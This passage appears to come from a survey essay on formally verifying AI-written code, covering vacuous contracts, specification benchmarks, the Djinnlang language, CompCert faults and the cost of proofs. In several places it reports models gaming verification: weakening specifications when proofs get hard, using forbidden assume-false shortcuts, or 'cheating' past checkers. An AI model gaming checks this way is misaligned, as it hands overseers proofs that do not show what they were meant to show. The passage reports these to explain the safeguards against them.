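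A precondition can also make a contract empty. With `requires a > b && b > a`, Dafny accepts any function body, because no inputs meet the precondition and a false statement implies anything. Dafny would expose this mistake as soon as other Dafny code called the function, since no caller could prove the precondition. But if only a Python program calls the compiled function, nothing checks the precondition.

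A weak contract can be deliberate. A bank might want a proof that `settle`, the payment function in the first section, never changes the total of the balances, and leave everything else to tests. But somebody who sees the word "verified" may wrongly assume that the proof covers the rest.

### What Dafny accepted when there was little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for the share of programs that a verifier accepts hides three kinds of failure. `Max` can illustrate all three:

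| Failure | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects the program | `Max` returns the smaller number | The verifier |
| The contract doesn't refer to the specification | `Max` has no postcondition | A search of the program's text |
| The specification allows wrong results | The result need only be at least *a* and *b* | Testing the postcondition on wrong results |

The middle row assumes that one file defines the specification as named conditions and another contains the code. The researchers' check passes a method if at least one of its postconditions mentions a condition or function from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds and needs no solver. However, it wrongly rejects a good postcondition that the writer put directly into the code, and it wrongly accepts a reference to a named condition that is always true.

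They applied the check to a pipeline that Yue Li and co-authors published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and the Dafny compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those accepted had a postcondition that referred to the specification. Another 3.4% had some other postcondition, and 94.7% had none.

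The prompt is probably the main reason. Its example method has no postcondition, only a list of test calls with their expected results, and the model followed the example. Dafny assumes those expected results during the proof and checks them when the program runs. Dafny still proved that the programs finish and don't read past the end of a list. Most of the programs were also right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The experiment is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.7 can write contracts, but it shows that a 99% acceptance rate can be almost no evidence that the contracts specify what was wanted.

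Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline requires the reference to the specification. Before they added the check, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted would have failed it. With the check in place, the pipeline produced Rust programs for two sets of problems, and the researchers ran hidden tests on those it had fully verified. The programs failed in 124 of 1,080 cases (11.5%) on one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the other. The researchers can't say how many of these failures came from weak specifications, because the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests could also be at fault.

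A further test applied stricter checks to 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. These checks included turning each postcondition into a program and running it on right and wrong answers. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. In most of the other cases, the program was presumably right but the contract was wrong, so the contract might not catch a fault introduced later.

### How well models turn a description into a contract

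Richter and Wehrheim gave three models the name, inputs and plain-English description of each HumanEval function, but not its code. They used one prompt to request preconditions and postconditions, and another, from earlier research, to request only postconditions. A contract failed if CrossHair found, within 60 seconds, an input that the contract allowed but the program wasn't meant to handle, or an allowed input on which the correct program broke the contract. Otherwise, it passed.

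Depending on the model, 66.7% to 81.1% of the full contracts passed, compared with 11.5% to 13.4% of the postconditions alone. This is partly because the prompt for postconditions alone didn't mention preconditions. When the researchers added the correct preconditions to both kinds, the full contracts still passed about 10 points more often, apparently because the models split the full contracts into several simple conditions.

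One task is to find the largest prime factor of a number *n*, where *n* is greater than 1 and not itself prime. The postcondition-only prompt produced the condition that the result divides *n* and that no number from 2 up to the result's square root divides the result. No precondition excluded *n* = 1, so CrossHair reported a fault in the correct program for that input. The postcondition also doesn't require the factor to be the largest, so it accepts 2 as the answer for 12. It even accepts 1 for every *n*, because there are no numbers from 2 up to the square root of 1 to test. It still passed all the benchmark's tests, because they check only correct results for valid inputs.

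Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used the same 164 tasks but had six models write the specifications in Rocq. The models saw a correct Python program as well as the description. A specification had to accept the correct output for every test input, about 756 per task on average, and reject ten wrong outputs. The researchers produced the wrong outputs by making small changes to the correct program, such as replacing one operator with another.

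Because Rocq can't simply run such a specification, a model had to prove that the specification accepted each correct output. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications did best, with 46 of 164 (28%) passing every stage. The rate was 15% for both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

These scores probably underestimate the models. The researchers also wrote specifications for all 164 tasks, which took several person-weeks, and experts reviewed them. Gemini, which also did the proving, could prove for only 50 of these (30%) that they accepted every correct output, so its own specifications did almost as well as the expert-reviewed ones. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak. The study shows more clearly that models had trouble with the notation. Rocq rejected 22% of Gemini's specifications and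 92% of DeepSeek's before any test of their meaning. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may write Rocq better.

HumanEval's tasks have clear descriptions and one right answer for each input. Requirements for business software are often vaguer, and none of these results shows how well a model would formalize them.

### Who should own the contracts?

If one model writes the code and the contracts, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A model that treats a negative payment as a refund will write a version of `settle` that accepts −50 cents and a contract that permits it, and the proof will succeed.

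*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a recent case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit in Lean, leading to 16 proposed changes that fixed faults. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove. They think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the results above support it. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, similarly warn that automating specifications with AI may give developers a false sense of security.

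One response is to put the contracts where the model can't edit them, as with Bend's laws when a server enforces the check. Danial and Khan saw a model fall back on the simplest specification when a postcondition was hard to prove, and a lock prevents that. But none of the studies here compares models with and without such a lock, so its benefit is only inferred. A lock also preserves bad contracts, so the team still needs a way to change them, and whoever approves a change has to understand it.

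A person can judge an example, such as `Max(3, 5)` being 5, more easily than a logical condition, and this one example exposes the function that returns 1000. In Marron's experiment with GPT-4, an example exposed the error and two postconditions would not have been enough, which supports using both examples and postconditions. Examples alone are weaker evidence than they look, since a function that always returns 5 would also pass the example for `Max`. In Richter and Wehrheim's study, between 59% and 87% of the postconditions without preconditions passed every test in the benchmark, but at most 13.4% survived CrossHair's search.

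A second model can review the contracts. Clover, a system that Chuyue Sun and others described in 2023, has a model reconstruct the code, the contract and the description from one another and rejects the program if the versions disagree. On small textbook programs in Dafny, it accepted up to 87% of the correct ones and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. That is encouraging, but the programs were simple and the faults were planted. A reviewer trained on similar data may also repeat the mistaken assumptions of the model that wrote the contracts. No reviewer can detect a requirement missing from both the code and the description, except by guessing what people usually want.

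### Testing a contract on wrong programs

Programmers can test a contract by checking whether it accepts programs they know are wrong. For `Max`, they might try a program that returns the smaller number, one that always returns *a*, and one that returns the larger number plus 995. If the contract accepts any of them, it is too weak, and the accepted program shows what is missing. This method requires plausible wrong programs but no expertise in logic.

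Richter and Wehrheim tested the contracts on wrong programs that an older version of ChatGPT had written for the same tasks, with a median of 55 per task. Using the contracts that had passed the earlier check, CrossHair caught between 69% and 74% of the wrong programs. For 58 to 69 of the 164 tasks, depending on the model, at least one of ten contracts caught all the wrong programs. In the Rocq study, by contrast, every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the test on wrong ones. That test was easier to pass, partly because it had only ten wrong outputs per task and a specification failed only if the model flagged it as possibly accepting a wrong output and then proved that it did.

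Faults from real software are a harder test. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, collected 90 bugs that Google's programmers had fixed. An agent read the repaired code without knowing about the bug, wrote contracts in plain English, and then wrote tests based on them. In 61% of cases, a single run produced contracts that covered the behavior the bug had violated. With five runs, at least one set of contracts did so in 79% of cases. The tests found the bug in 55% of cases when the contracts covered that behavior and in 19% when they didn't. The contracts may not account for the whole difference, because some bugs may be harder both to describe and to test.

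Even when given the correct code, the agent missed the relevant requirement about four times in ten. Tufano and colleagues' method lets a developer correct the contracts before the agent writes the tests, but they didn't study whether this helps.

### Programs that consist only of a specification

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, go furthest in separating the two roles. In their language, Djinnlang, people write only specifications, and a model writes the code and proofs. In Djinnlang's notation, the maximum of two numbers is:

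```
func max(a: int, b: int) -> r: int:
    a <= r
    b <= r
    r = a || r = b
```

Each line is a condition that the result must meet, and `=` means equality, not assignment. A conventional translator turns the conditions into a Dafny specification and a list of obligations with empty bodies. The model must write a function that terminates and prove that its result meets the conditions. It must also prove that such a result exists for every valid input, which exposes contradictory conditions.

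The unusual obligation is unambiguity. If *q*(*x*, *o*) means that output *o* meets the conditions for input *x*, the model must prove, for every valid *x*, that

*q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂) ⇒ *o*₁ = *o*₂.

For `max`, *o*₁ is either *a* or *b*, and *o*₂ is at least as large as both, so *o*₂ ≥ *o*₁. By the same argument, *o*₁ ≥ *o*₂, so they are equal. If the writer leaves out the condition that the output is *a* or *b*, the contract allows both 5 and 1000 for inputs 3 and 5, so no proof exists and the program doesn't compile. The rule catches this omission without anyone having to think of a wrong program first. It would also have caught a gap in the contracts for `settle`. If Ana can't afford both of her payments, the result depends on which one the function tries first, so the writer would have to specify the order.

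To stop the model from changing the problem, the tool translates the specification again before each check, so an edited copy has no effect. It also requires every obligation to appear word for word and rejects solutions that contain Dafny's commands for assuming a fact or skipping a proof.

The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator, whose specification has 4,088 lines and produced 2,106 obligations. While drafting it, the researchers found four errors in the specification because an obligation could not be proved. GPT-6 Astra then completed the whole translator in one run that took several days and would have cost an estimated $1,950 at list prices. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also each completed three smaller programs, including a Sudoku solver, without changing the specifications.

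These results show that the arrangement can work for programs of this size, but an unambiguous specification can still be wrong. If the writer of `max` reverses both inequalities, the conditions unambiguously describe the smaller number, and every proof still succeeds. Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in several ways, so that a mistake in one line contradicts another. This helps with accidental errors, but not with a requirement that the writer has misunderstood.

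The specifications also aren't much shorter than code. The Sudoku solver's specification has 70 lines, and Astra's first implementation has 76. For a compression program, the specification has 81 lines and Astra's code 72. A person who reviews specifications instead of code may read almost as much. The reading may be easier, since the Sudoku specification mostly states the rules of the puzzle and leaves the search method to the model, but the researchers didn't test this with readers. Models wrote the specifications for the three smaller programs, and the researchers checked them.

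Unambiguity can require specifying details the writer doesn't care about, such as the exact wording of every error message. It also covers only results, so the model can still choose a slow method. Both models met the same Sudoku specification, but after a round of optimization, Fable's solver took 0.13 seconds on the hard puzzles and Astra's took 47.8 seconds.

### What a correct proof leaves out

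Even a specification with no gaps covers only what somebody thought of. The bank might be legally required to report large payments, and `settle` could meet a perfect contract about balances without reporting any. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Djinnlang's unambiguity rule doesn't help, because it applies only to outputs the writer chose to describe.

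A proof also depends on its trusted base, which for a Djinnlang program includes the translator, Dafny, the Boogie tool that Dafny uses to prepare formulas, Z3, and the code that connects the program to files and screens. Some projects add their own assumptions. Lean (2026) describes Anneal, a tool that lets Rust developers write Lean contracts in comments beside their code. If a piece of `unsafe` code is opaque to Anneal, the developer can state its contract as an axiom, and the proof assumes that the code satisfies it.

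Other work makes the trusted base smaller. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The proofs are about the instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the project's size as a billion lines of Rocq. Users don't need to read those proofs, but they need to know which properties were proved, because a library can be free of a certain kind of memory error and still return wrong answers. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, complains that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

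Finally, the proof assumes that the world outside the program behaves as described. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, as saying that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the code. Inc. Russia doesn't say whether the faults lay in the specification, the trusted base or elsewhere. Antithesis also has a commercial interest in testing.

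### Faults in a verified C compiler

A better documented case is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that its verified stages preserve the meaning of a program. John Regehr and three colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with millions of random C programs, and published the results in 2011. One of the faults that they found in CompCert affected this function:

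```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the numbers as if they couldn't be negative. This fault and five similar ones were in the front end, the part that reads C and prepares it for the later stages. The developers hadn't verified the front end, so the proof was correct but didn't cover that part.

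Another fault was in the specification of the processor. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction that contained the number −44,432, although the instruction has only 16 bits for the number and can't hold one below −32,768. The description of PowerPC in the proof left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, to reject numbers that didn't fit. The assembler did reject the number, so no wrong program resulted.

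CompCert's developers responded to the front-end faults by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between kinds of numbers. The testers also strongly defended verification. They had found errors in the optimizing stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which the proof covered. After the repairs, they tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no program that it compiled wrongly.

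## Can AI models write well in restricted languages?

The restrictions described so far all make more work for the writer, such as listing effects, dividing memory between owners or finding loop invariants. Critics of new languages expect models to do this work badly because they learned to program from existing code, most of which is in a few languages. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub finds about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files. Supporters reply that a model can learn a small, regular language from its manual, and that a strict compiler will report its mistakes.

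Both sides could be right, because familiarity with the language should matter most on a model's first attempt at a task, and compiler messages can only help on later attempts. The number of attempts a study allows therefore affects which side its results seem to support.

### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) compared nine models in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean that a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Tegmark, who argued for deploying proved code instead of neural networks, is a co-author.

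The researchers collected 12,504 specifications and kept the 10,868 that compiled and had the right format. Some came from earlier sets of verification problems, such as DafnyBench. Others came from Python exercises (HumanEval and APPS), for which a model had to write the specification, or from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The researchers also wrote 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on. A model then translated specifications from one language into the others, and another model compared the translations with the originals.

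Each of the nine models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had five attempts at each task, or ten for the large-number tasks. After a failure, the model received the checker's error messages. An attempt succeeded if the checker accepted it and a script found no forbidden shortcut, such as a command to assume a false statement.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
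|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but no single model achieved them. Some successes were also easier than they look. In a sample the researchers read, about 9% of solved tasks had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations.

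### Why the benchmark doesn't rank the languages

The same task can require more proof in Verus than in Dafny. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but Verus programs use Rust's machine integers, so a model that averages two numbers as (*a* + *b*) / 2 must also prove that the sum fits into 64 bits. Attempting such a proof would have revealed the overflow bug in Java's binary search. A lower score in Verus is therefore partly due to the stronger guarantee that the model has to prove.

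Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics. The setup may also have put Lean at a disadvantage. A person working in Lean can see after every step what remains to be proved, whereas the models got this information only after submitting a complete attempt.

The results for individual sources show that the order of the languages isn't fixed. The table gives the share of tasks that at least one model solved:

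| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| NumPy, simple format | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| NumPy, format for `mvcgen` | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| Large-number arithmetic | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Lean matched Verus on two sources and beat it on two others. It did worst on NumPy tasks written for `mvcgen`, the tool for verifying Lean programs with loops and changing variables. The tool was new at the time, and Bursuc and colleagues expect scores to rise once models have trained on examples of its use. Lean scored 7.6% on these tasks and 52.5% on the other NumPy set, which suggests that familiarity matters even within one language, although the two sets contained different tasks. Lean's HumanEval tasks also came from a separate benchmark, so the HumanEval row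 doesn't compare identical specifications.

### The same contracts in three languages

In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize the vericoding benchmark for this lack of alignment. Success in one language might require proving only that a program stays within array bounds, while success in another requires proving that its result is right. They had experts write contracts for 77 textbook algorithms, giving each contract the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The algorithms are harder than most benchmark tasks. One inserts an item into a red-black tree, and the proof must show that the whole tree stays balanced.

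A second model read every program that passed the checker and rejected those that had cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the task required. The table gives the share that remained:

| Model and number of repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

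Dafny still leads in the fairer comparison, but whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues attribute Dafny's lead to its automation and its simpler treatment of memory. Familiarity with the underlying language doesn't explain it, since Verus programs are written in Rust, which is far more common than Dafny. In Dafny, the models could usually write valid code and use their repairs to fix its logic. In Verus, they often failed to write code that the tool could parse, and in Lean they sometimes used proof commands or lemmas that don't exist.

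Resemblance to a familiar language may even cause mistakes. Verus allows unlimited integers only in contracts and proofs, but Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriContest* that models often copied these types into the executable code. Those programs wouldn't compile, even if the algorithm was right.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Lean. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the contracts identical sometimes meant stating them in a way that is awkward to use in Lean proofs.

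### What repeated attempts add

Several studies from 2026 show how much the number of attempts matters. Breen and colleagues turned 250 programming contest problems into Dafny tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in one attempt. The researchers' system, AxDafny, solved 56.4% with up to 20 attempts, using Dafny's error messages and a running summary of earlier mistakes. It solved 75% of the easy problems but only 28% of the hard ones.

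These results are for writing a program and its proof together. Supplying missing proof steps for a finished program is easier, and AxDafny did so for 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, used together, supplied both contracts and proof steps for 98.2% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs within eight attempts.

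Xie and colleagues tested whether error messages help a model more than extra attempts alone, which might succeed by luck. Their benchmark, VeriContest, contains 1,006 contest problems in Rust, with contracts and proofs for Verus. On a sample of 200 problems, they gave GPT-5.5 the program and the contract and asked for the proof. It succeeded on 20.5% of the problems with ten independent attempts, and on 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair after Verus's error messages. This supports the claim that feedback can make up for some of what a model lacks in training.

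Weaker models benefit less from further rounds of repair. GLM-4.7-Flash gained nothing from them on the same sample. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its score in Dafny over 15 rounds, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust programs less often when given a Verus contract, even alongside an English description. It solved 97.5% of the problems from the English description alone, 77.4% from the contract alone, and 84.5% from both. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contains many English problems with solutions but few contracts with solutions. When asked to write the contract, program and proof from English in one attempt, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.8% of the problems.

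### VeriContest five months later

Later models did much better. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 proved the programs for the whole benchmark correct in Lean. They work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the tool they tested.

The Rust-Prover tool translates Rust into Lean functions that don't mutate data, removing references much as the Move Prover does. The program can therefore stay in a familiar language while the model writes the proof about the mutation-free Lean version.

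The benchmark then had 1,007 problems, which became 1,325 theorems. Opus 5.5 proved all of them, including 71% at the first official check, although it could test drafts in Lean before each check. Lean was the hardest of the three languages for 2025 models, so the obstacle they faced was not a fixed limit.

Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 in one attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, though a model could still have learned a useful invariant from the Verus version.

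Much of the change seems to come from stronger models. On a sample of ten of the Lean theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts at various settings. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, used the same tool and proved all ten at every setting except the lowest, where it proved eight. However, the agents in the main run also had worked examples and could consult earlier proofs, so their success may not be due to the model alone.

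These results concern proofs for programs and contracts that already existed. A model had to restate some of the contracts for Rust-Prover. The researchers checked the restated contracts for 658 of the 1,007 problems against the benchmark's tests, and had an agent review most of the others or a sample of them. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the method will work on their customers' software, where someone has to write the contracts from scratch.

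### How large are the programs?

Contest problems need clever algorithms but short programs. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines and its proof has 94. Programs in DafnyBench average about 53 lines, according to *DafnyPro* (2026). Bursuc and colleagues say models can typically solve their tasks in under 100 lines.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to ordinary software by adding contracts to 500 real faults in Python projects. The projects are large, but the average fix changes only two functions and 14 lines. Proving a whole project correct would be impractical, so the researchers model only the changed code. They use axioms to describe the existing functions it calls, and they tested these axioms but did not prove them. An agent must write the fix in a language that a verifier can check and provide a matching Python version for the project.

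Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the faults without help, judging by hidden tests. When the researchers supplied a correct contract and also required a proof, it succeeded on 95.0% with Nagini, a verifier for Python with declared types. The rate was 94.0% with Velvet, which adds loops and changing variables to Lean, and 93.6% with Lean itself. With the same tasks, model and budget, the three tools' results differed by less than two percentage points. The large gaps between languages in 2025 may therefore have depended on the models and their limited number of attempts. Small fixes may also leave little room for the results to differ.

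The gain over 85% came mostly from the agent knowing what the fix should do. When Opus had to write its own contract and prove its code against it, the success rate stayed between 84.0% and 85.4%. Its contracts were mostly right about the functions they covered, but they often left out functions that the fix also had to change. A careful specification in structured English raised the share of fixes that passed the hidden tests to 97.8%, more than the formal contracts did, but it gave the agent no proof that its code was correct. When other models searched for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the known correct ones, only 80.0% passed this check.

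Larger programs are harder to verify because their functions depend on one another. For example, one function might count the customers with unpaid bills, and another might divide the total debt by that count to find the average. The first function's specification can correctly guarantee a count of zero or more, and the second's can reasonably require a count above zero. Each function passes verification on its own, but the combination fails because the count could be zero. The writer has to add a check for this case or a precondition that covers the whole chain of calls.

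*Re:Form* (2025) describes a way to generate many tests of this skill. A model joins randomly chosen single-function exercises into Python programs in which one function passes its result to the next, then translates the programs into Dafny. Benchmarks of this kind, including DafnyComp, require contracts that fit together. Xu and colleagues, who introduced DafnyComp in 2025, found that models that did well on single functions did much worse on these chains. Those results are for 2025 models, and the translator that GPT-6 Astra completed for Djinnlang suggests that the strongest models can now handle much larger programs, although people had already settled the specification in that case.

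| Study | What the model had to write | Size of the program | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny program and proof | Typically under 100 lines | 67.5% for the best model |
| Breen and colleagues | Missing proof steps in Dafny | About 53 lines on average | 92.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Verus proof | Median of 33 lines, plus 94 of proof | 48.5% after ten repairs |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean proof | Same benchmark | 100% |
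| Ma and colleagues | Fix and proof, with the contract supplied | 14 changed lines on average | 93.6–95.0% |

A program proved correct can still be too slow to use. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified programs on the original contest tests. Of the verified solutions, 32 of 75 passed on easy problems and only 6 of 52 on medium ones. The rest ran out of time or memory, partly because the contracts didn't limit either, so the model could choose a slow method that was easier to prove, and partly because Dafny's translation into Python can produce slow code.

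### Languages that models have hardly seen

Dafny, Verus and Lean all appear in training data, even if rarely, so new languages such as Vera are a better test of whether a model can learn from a manual. Willison (2025) argues that most languages resemble existing ones, so a writer needs to learn only a few details, such as how to write a loop or define a function. These details, with examples, fit in a few thousand tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). His hunch is that an agent will write the new language very well if it can also run a compiler and correct its errors.

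Vera's own benchmark appears to support him. Its developers report 93% correct programs for the strongest models, about the same as in Python, although the models had presumably seen no Vera in training. *VeraBench* consists of 50 problems, and the project published these results for six models:

| Model | Correct in Python | Correct in Vera | Vera compared with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 100% | 14 points higher |
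| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 91% | 5 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 88% | 8 points lower |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 79% | 17 points lower |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 15 points lower |

The 93% is the average of the first three rows. Their average in Python is also 93%, but only because Kimi K2.5 did unusually badly in Python. The other five models all did better in Python than in Vera, and the averages across all six are 86.5% for Vera and 92.5% for Python. Some problems must also be missing from the scores, since 91% of 50 is not a whole number. With so few problems and only one run of each, luck could change the order. Still, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored near 80%, which shows that a manual can teach a model a good deal of a language it has never seen.

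*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. It tested five models on 80 problems in deliberately strange languages. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. To add the number in one memory cell to the number in the next, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, a loop that takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the best score in the strange languages was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level.

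The models had each language's full documentation, and in some runs they could revise a program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The documentation and feedback that Willison recommends were therefore not enough for the models to write well in these languages, at least with up to five revisions.

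However, his argument assumes that a new language resembles existing ones, and these languages were designed to be different. Sharma and Chopra describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of rare languages closer to Python, in which examples raised accuracy in a language called Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra think the model could draw on its knowledge of Python.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the scores in the strange languages either, so the design of a language evidently matters too. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub projects for Brainfuck, where the best score was 6.2%. They counted 125 for Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and the best score there was 0%. The models did best in the rarest of the three, Befunge-98, which arranges commands on a grid. It had 86 projects and a best score of 11.2%.

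The languages proposed for checkable code are much closer to Python than to Brainfuck. Aver's functions and pattern matching would look familiar to a Haskell programmer, and Vera differs from ordinary languages mainly in its contracts and numbered variables. Willison's method should work better for them, and the limited evidence from Vera supports this. Designers should still be wary of removing features just because a checker doesn't need them, since Brainfuck has very few features and even simple programs are hard to write in it.

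### Type-constrained decoding

Compiler messages help a model only after it has made a mistake, but type-constrained decoding prevents some mistakes while the model is writing. A language model writes a program one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. In type-constrained decoding, a checker reads the unfinished program and removes any token after which no well-typed program is possible, and the model chooses from the rest.

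Suppose a model is writing TypeScript, `name` holds text, and the program so far is:

```typescript
const n: number = name.
```

The checker can allow `length`, because the length of a text is a number. It must reject `size`, because text has no such property. It also has to allow `toUpperCase`, which returns text although the program needs a number, because the model could continue with `name.toUpperCase().length`, which is a number. It then prevents the model from ending the statement straight after `toUpperCase()`. To decide what to allow, the checker has to search for a sequence of operations that leads from the current type to the required one.

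Mündler, He and colleagues presented this method for TypeScript at the programming languages conference PLDI in 2025. They tested it on open-weight models, the largest with somewhat more than 30 billion parameters. The method more than halved compilation errors, and the models also wrote more working programs. Enforcing grammar alone would prevent far fewer errors, since `name.size` is grammatical.

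It is unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 would still gain much. When agents wrote Scala for TACIT, they rarely had to retry a program, so preventing those errors would save little. The method could help more with notation that is difficult for models, such as Rocq's. It would also stop a model from using Verus's proof-only integers in executable code. However, the method has to intervene at every token, so teams can apply it to models they run themselves but usually not to a company's closed model.

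For a new language, the method could replace some of the missing training data, because the model wouldn't have to remember which operations exist. If the types include effects, the same checker could prevent a function without the network effect from calling the network. It couldn't enforce most contracts this way. For example, to know whether an unfinished sorting function can still meet its postcondition, the checker would have to reason about every way of finishing the function.

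### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

To find out whether a language's design helps models, researchers would have to change the design and keep everything else the same. The tasks, the meaning of the contracts, the model, its tools and the number of attempts should match, and the documentation and error messages should be equally good. Tests should also check that the programs run fast enough, so that a language doesn't score better because it lets the model choose an easy method that is too slow to be useful.

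Training is the hardest factor to control. A model's training data contains different amounts of Dafny, Rust and Lean, and outsiders can't see how much of each. The data may also include answers to the benchmarks. *SpecRL* (2026) warns that models may have been trained on programs related to DafnyBench and DafnyComp, because both are public.

AlgoVeri uses matching contracts across languages, and SWE-Proof matches almost everything except training. But Dafny, Nagini and Lean differ in dozens of ways, so neither study can show which feature made a difference. Other researchers have varied one feature within a single language. Yu and Martins compared recursion with loops in WhyML, and Odersky and colleagues compared Scala with and without a wrapper for secrets. Staying within one language avoids much of the training problem, but each of these comparisons tests only one restriction.

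A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of a new language that no model has seen, with only one feature changed between them. Vera would suit this well. An independent team could make a version of Vera with ordinary variable names, rewrite the manual to match, and have the same models solve a few hundred problems in each version. That would test Allan's claim that models do better without names. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment for Vera or any of the other new languages.

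## What does checkable code cost to write and maintain?

The concern in the 2019 LessWrong answer was that a safety-minded project using a demanding language would lose to a careless one. How far it falls behind depends on how much of its code it proves correct and how much longer that part takes. Suppose a team proves a tenth of its code, and the proofs triple the time for that tenth. The whole job then takes 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 times as long. If the team proves all of its code, the job takes three times as long.

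AI narrows this gap only if it speeds up proofs more than ordinary programming, because the careless team has the same models. If models make programming ten times faster but proofs only five times faster, the team that proves everything goes from taking three times as long as its rival to taking five times as long. The careless team also has to repair faults that a proof would have prevented, but by then it may have won the customers.

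### The seL4 kernel, before AI proof writing

People usually measure the effort of proof against seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code met its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

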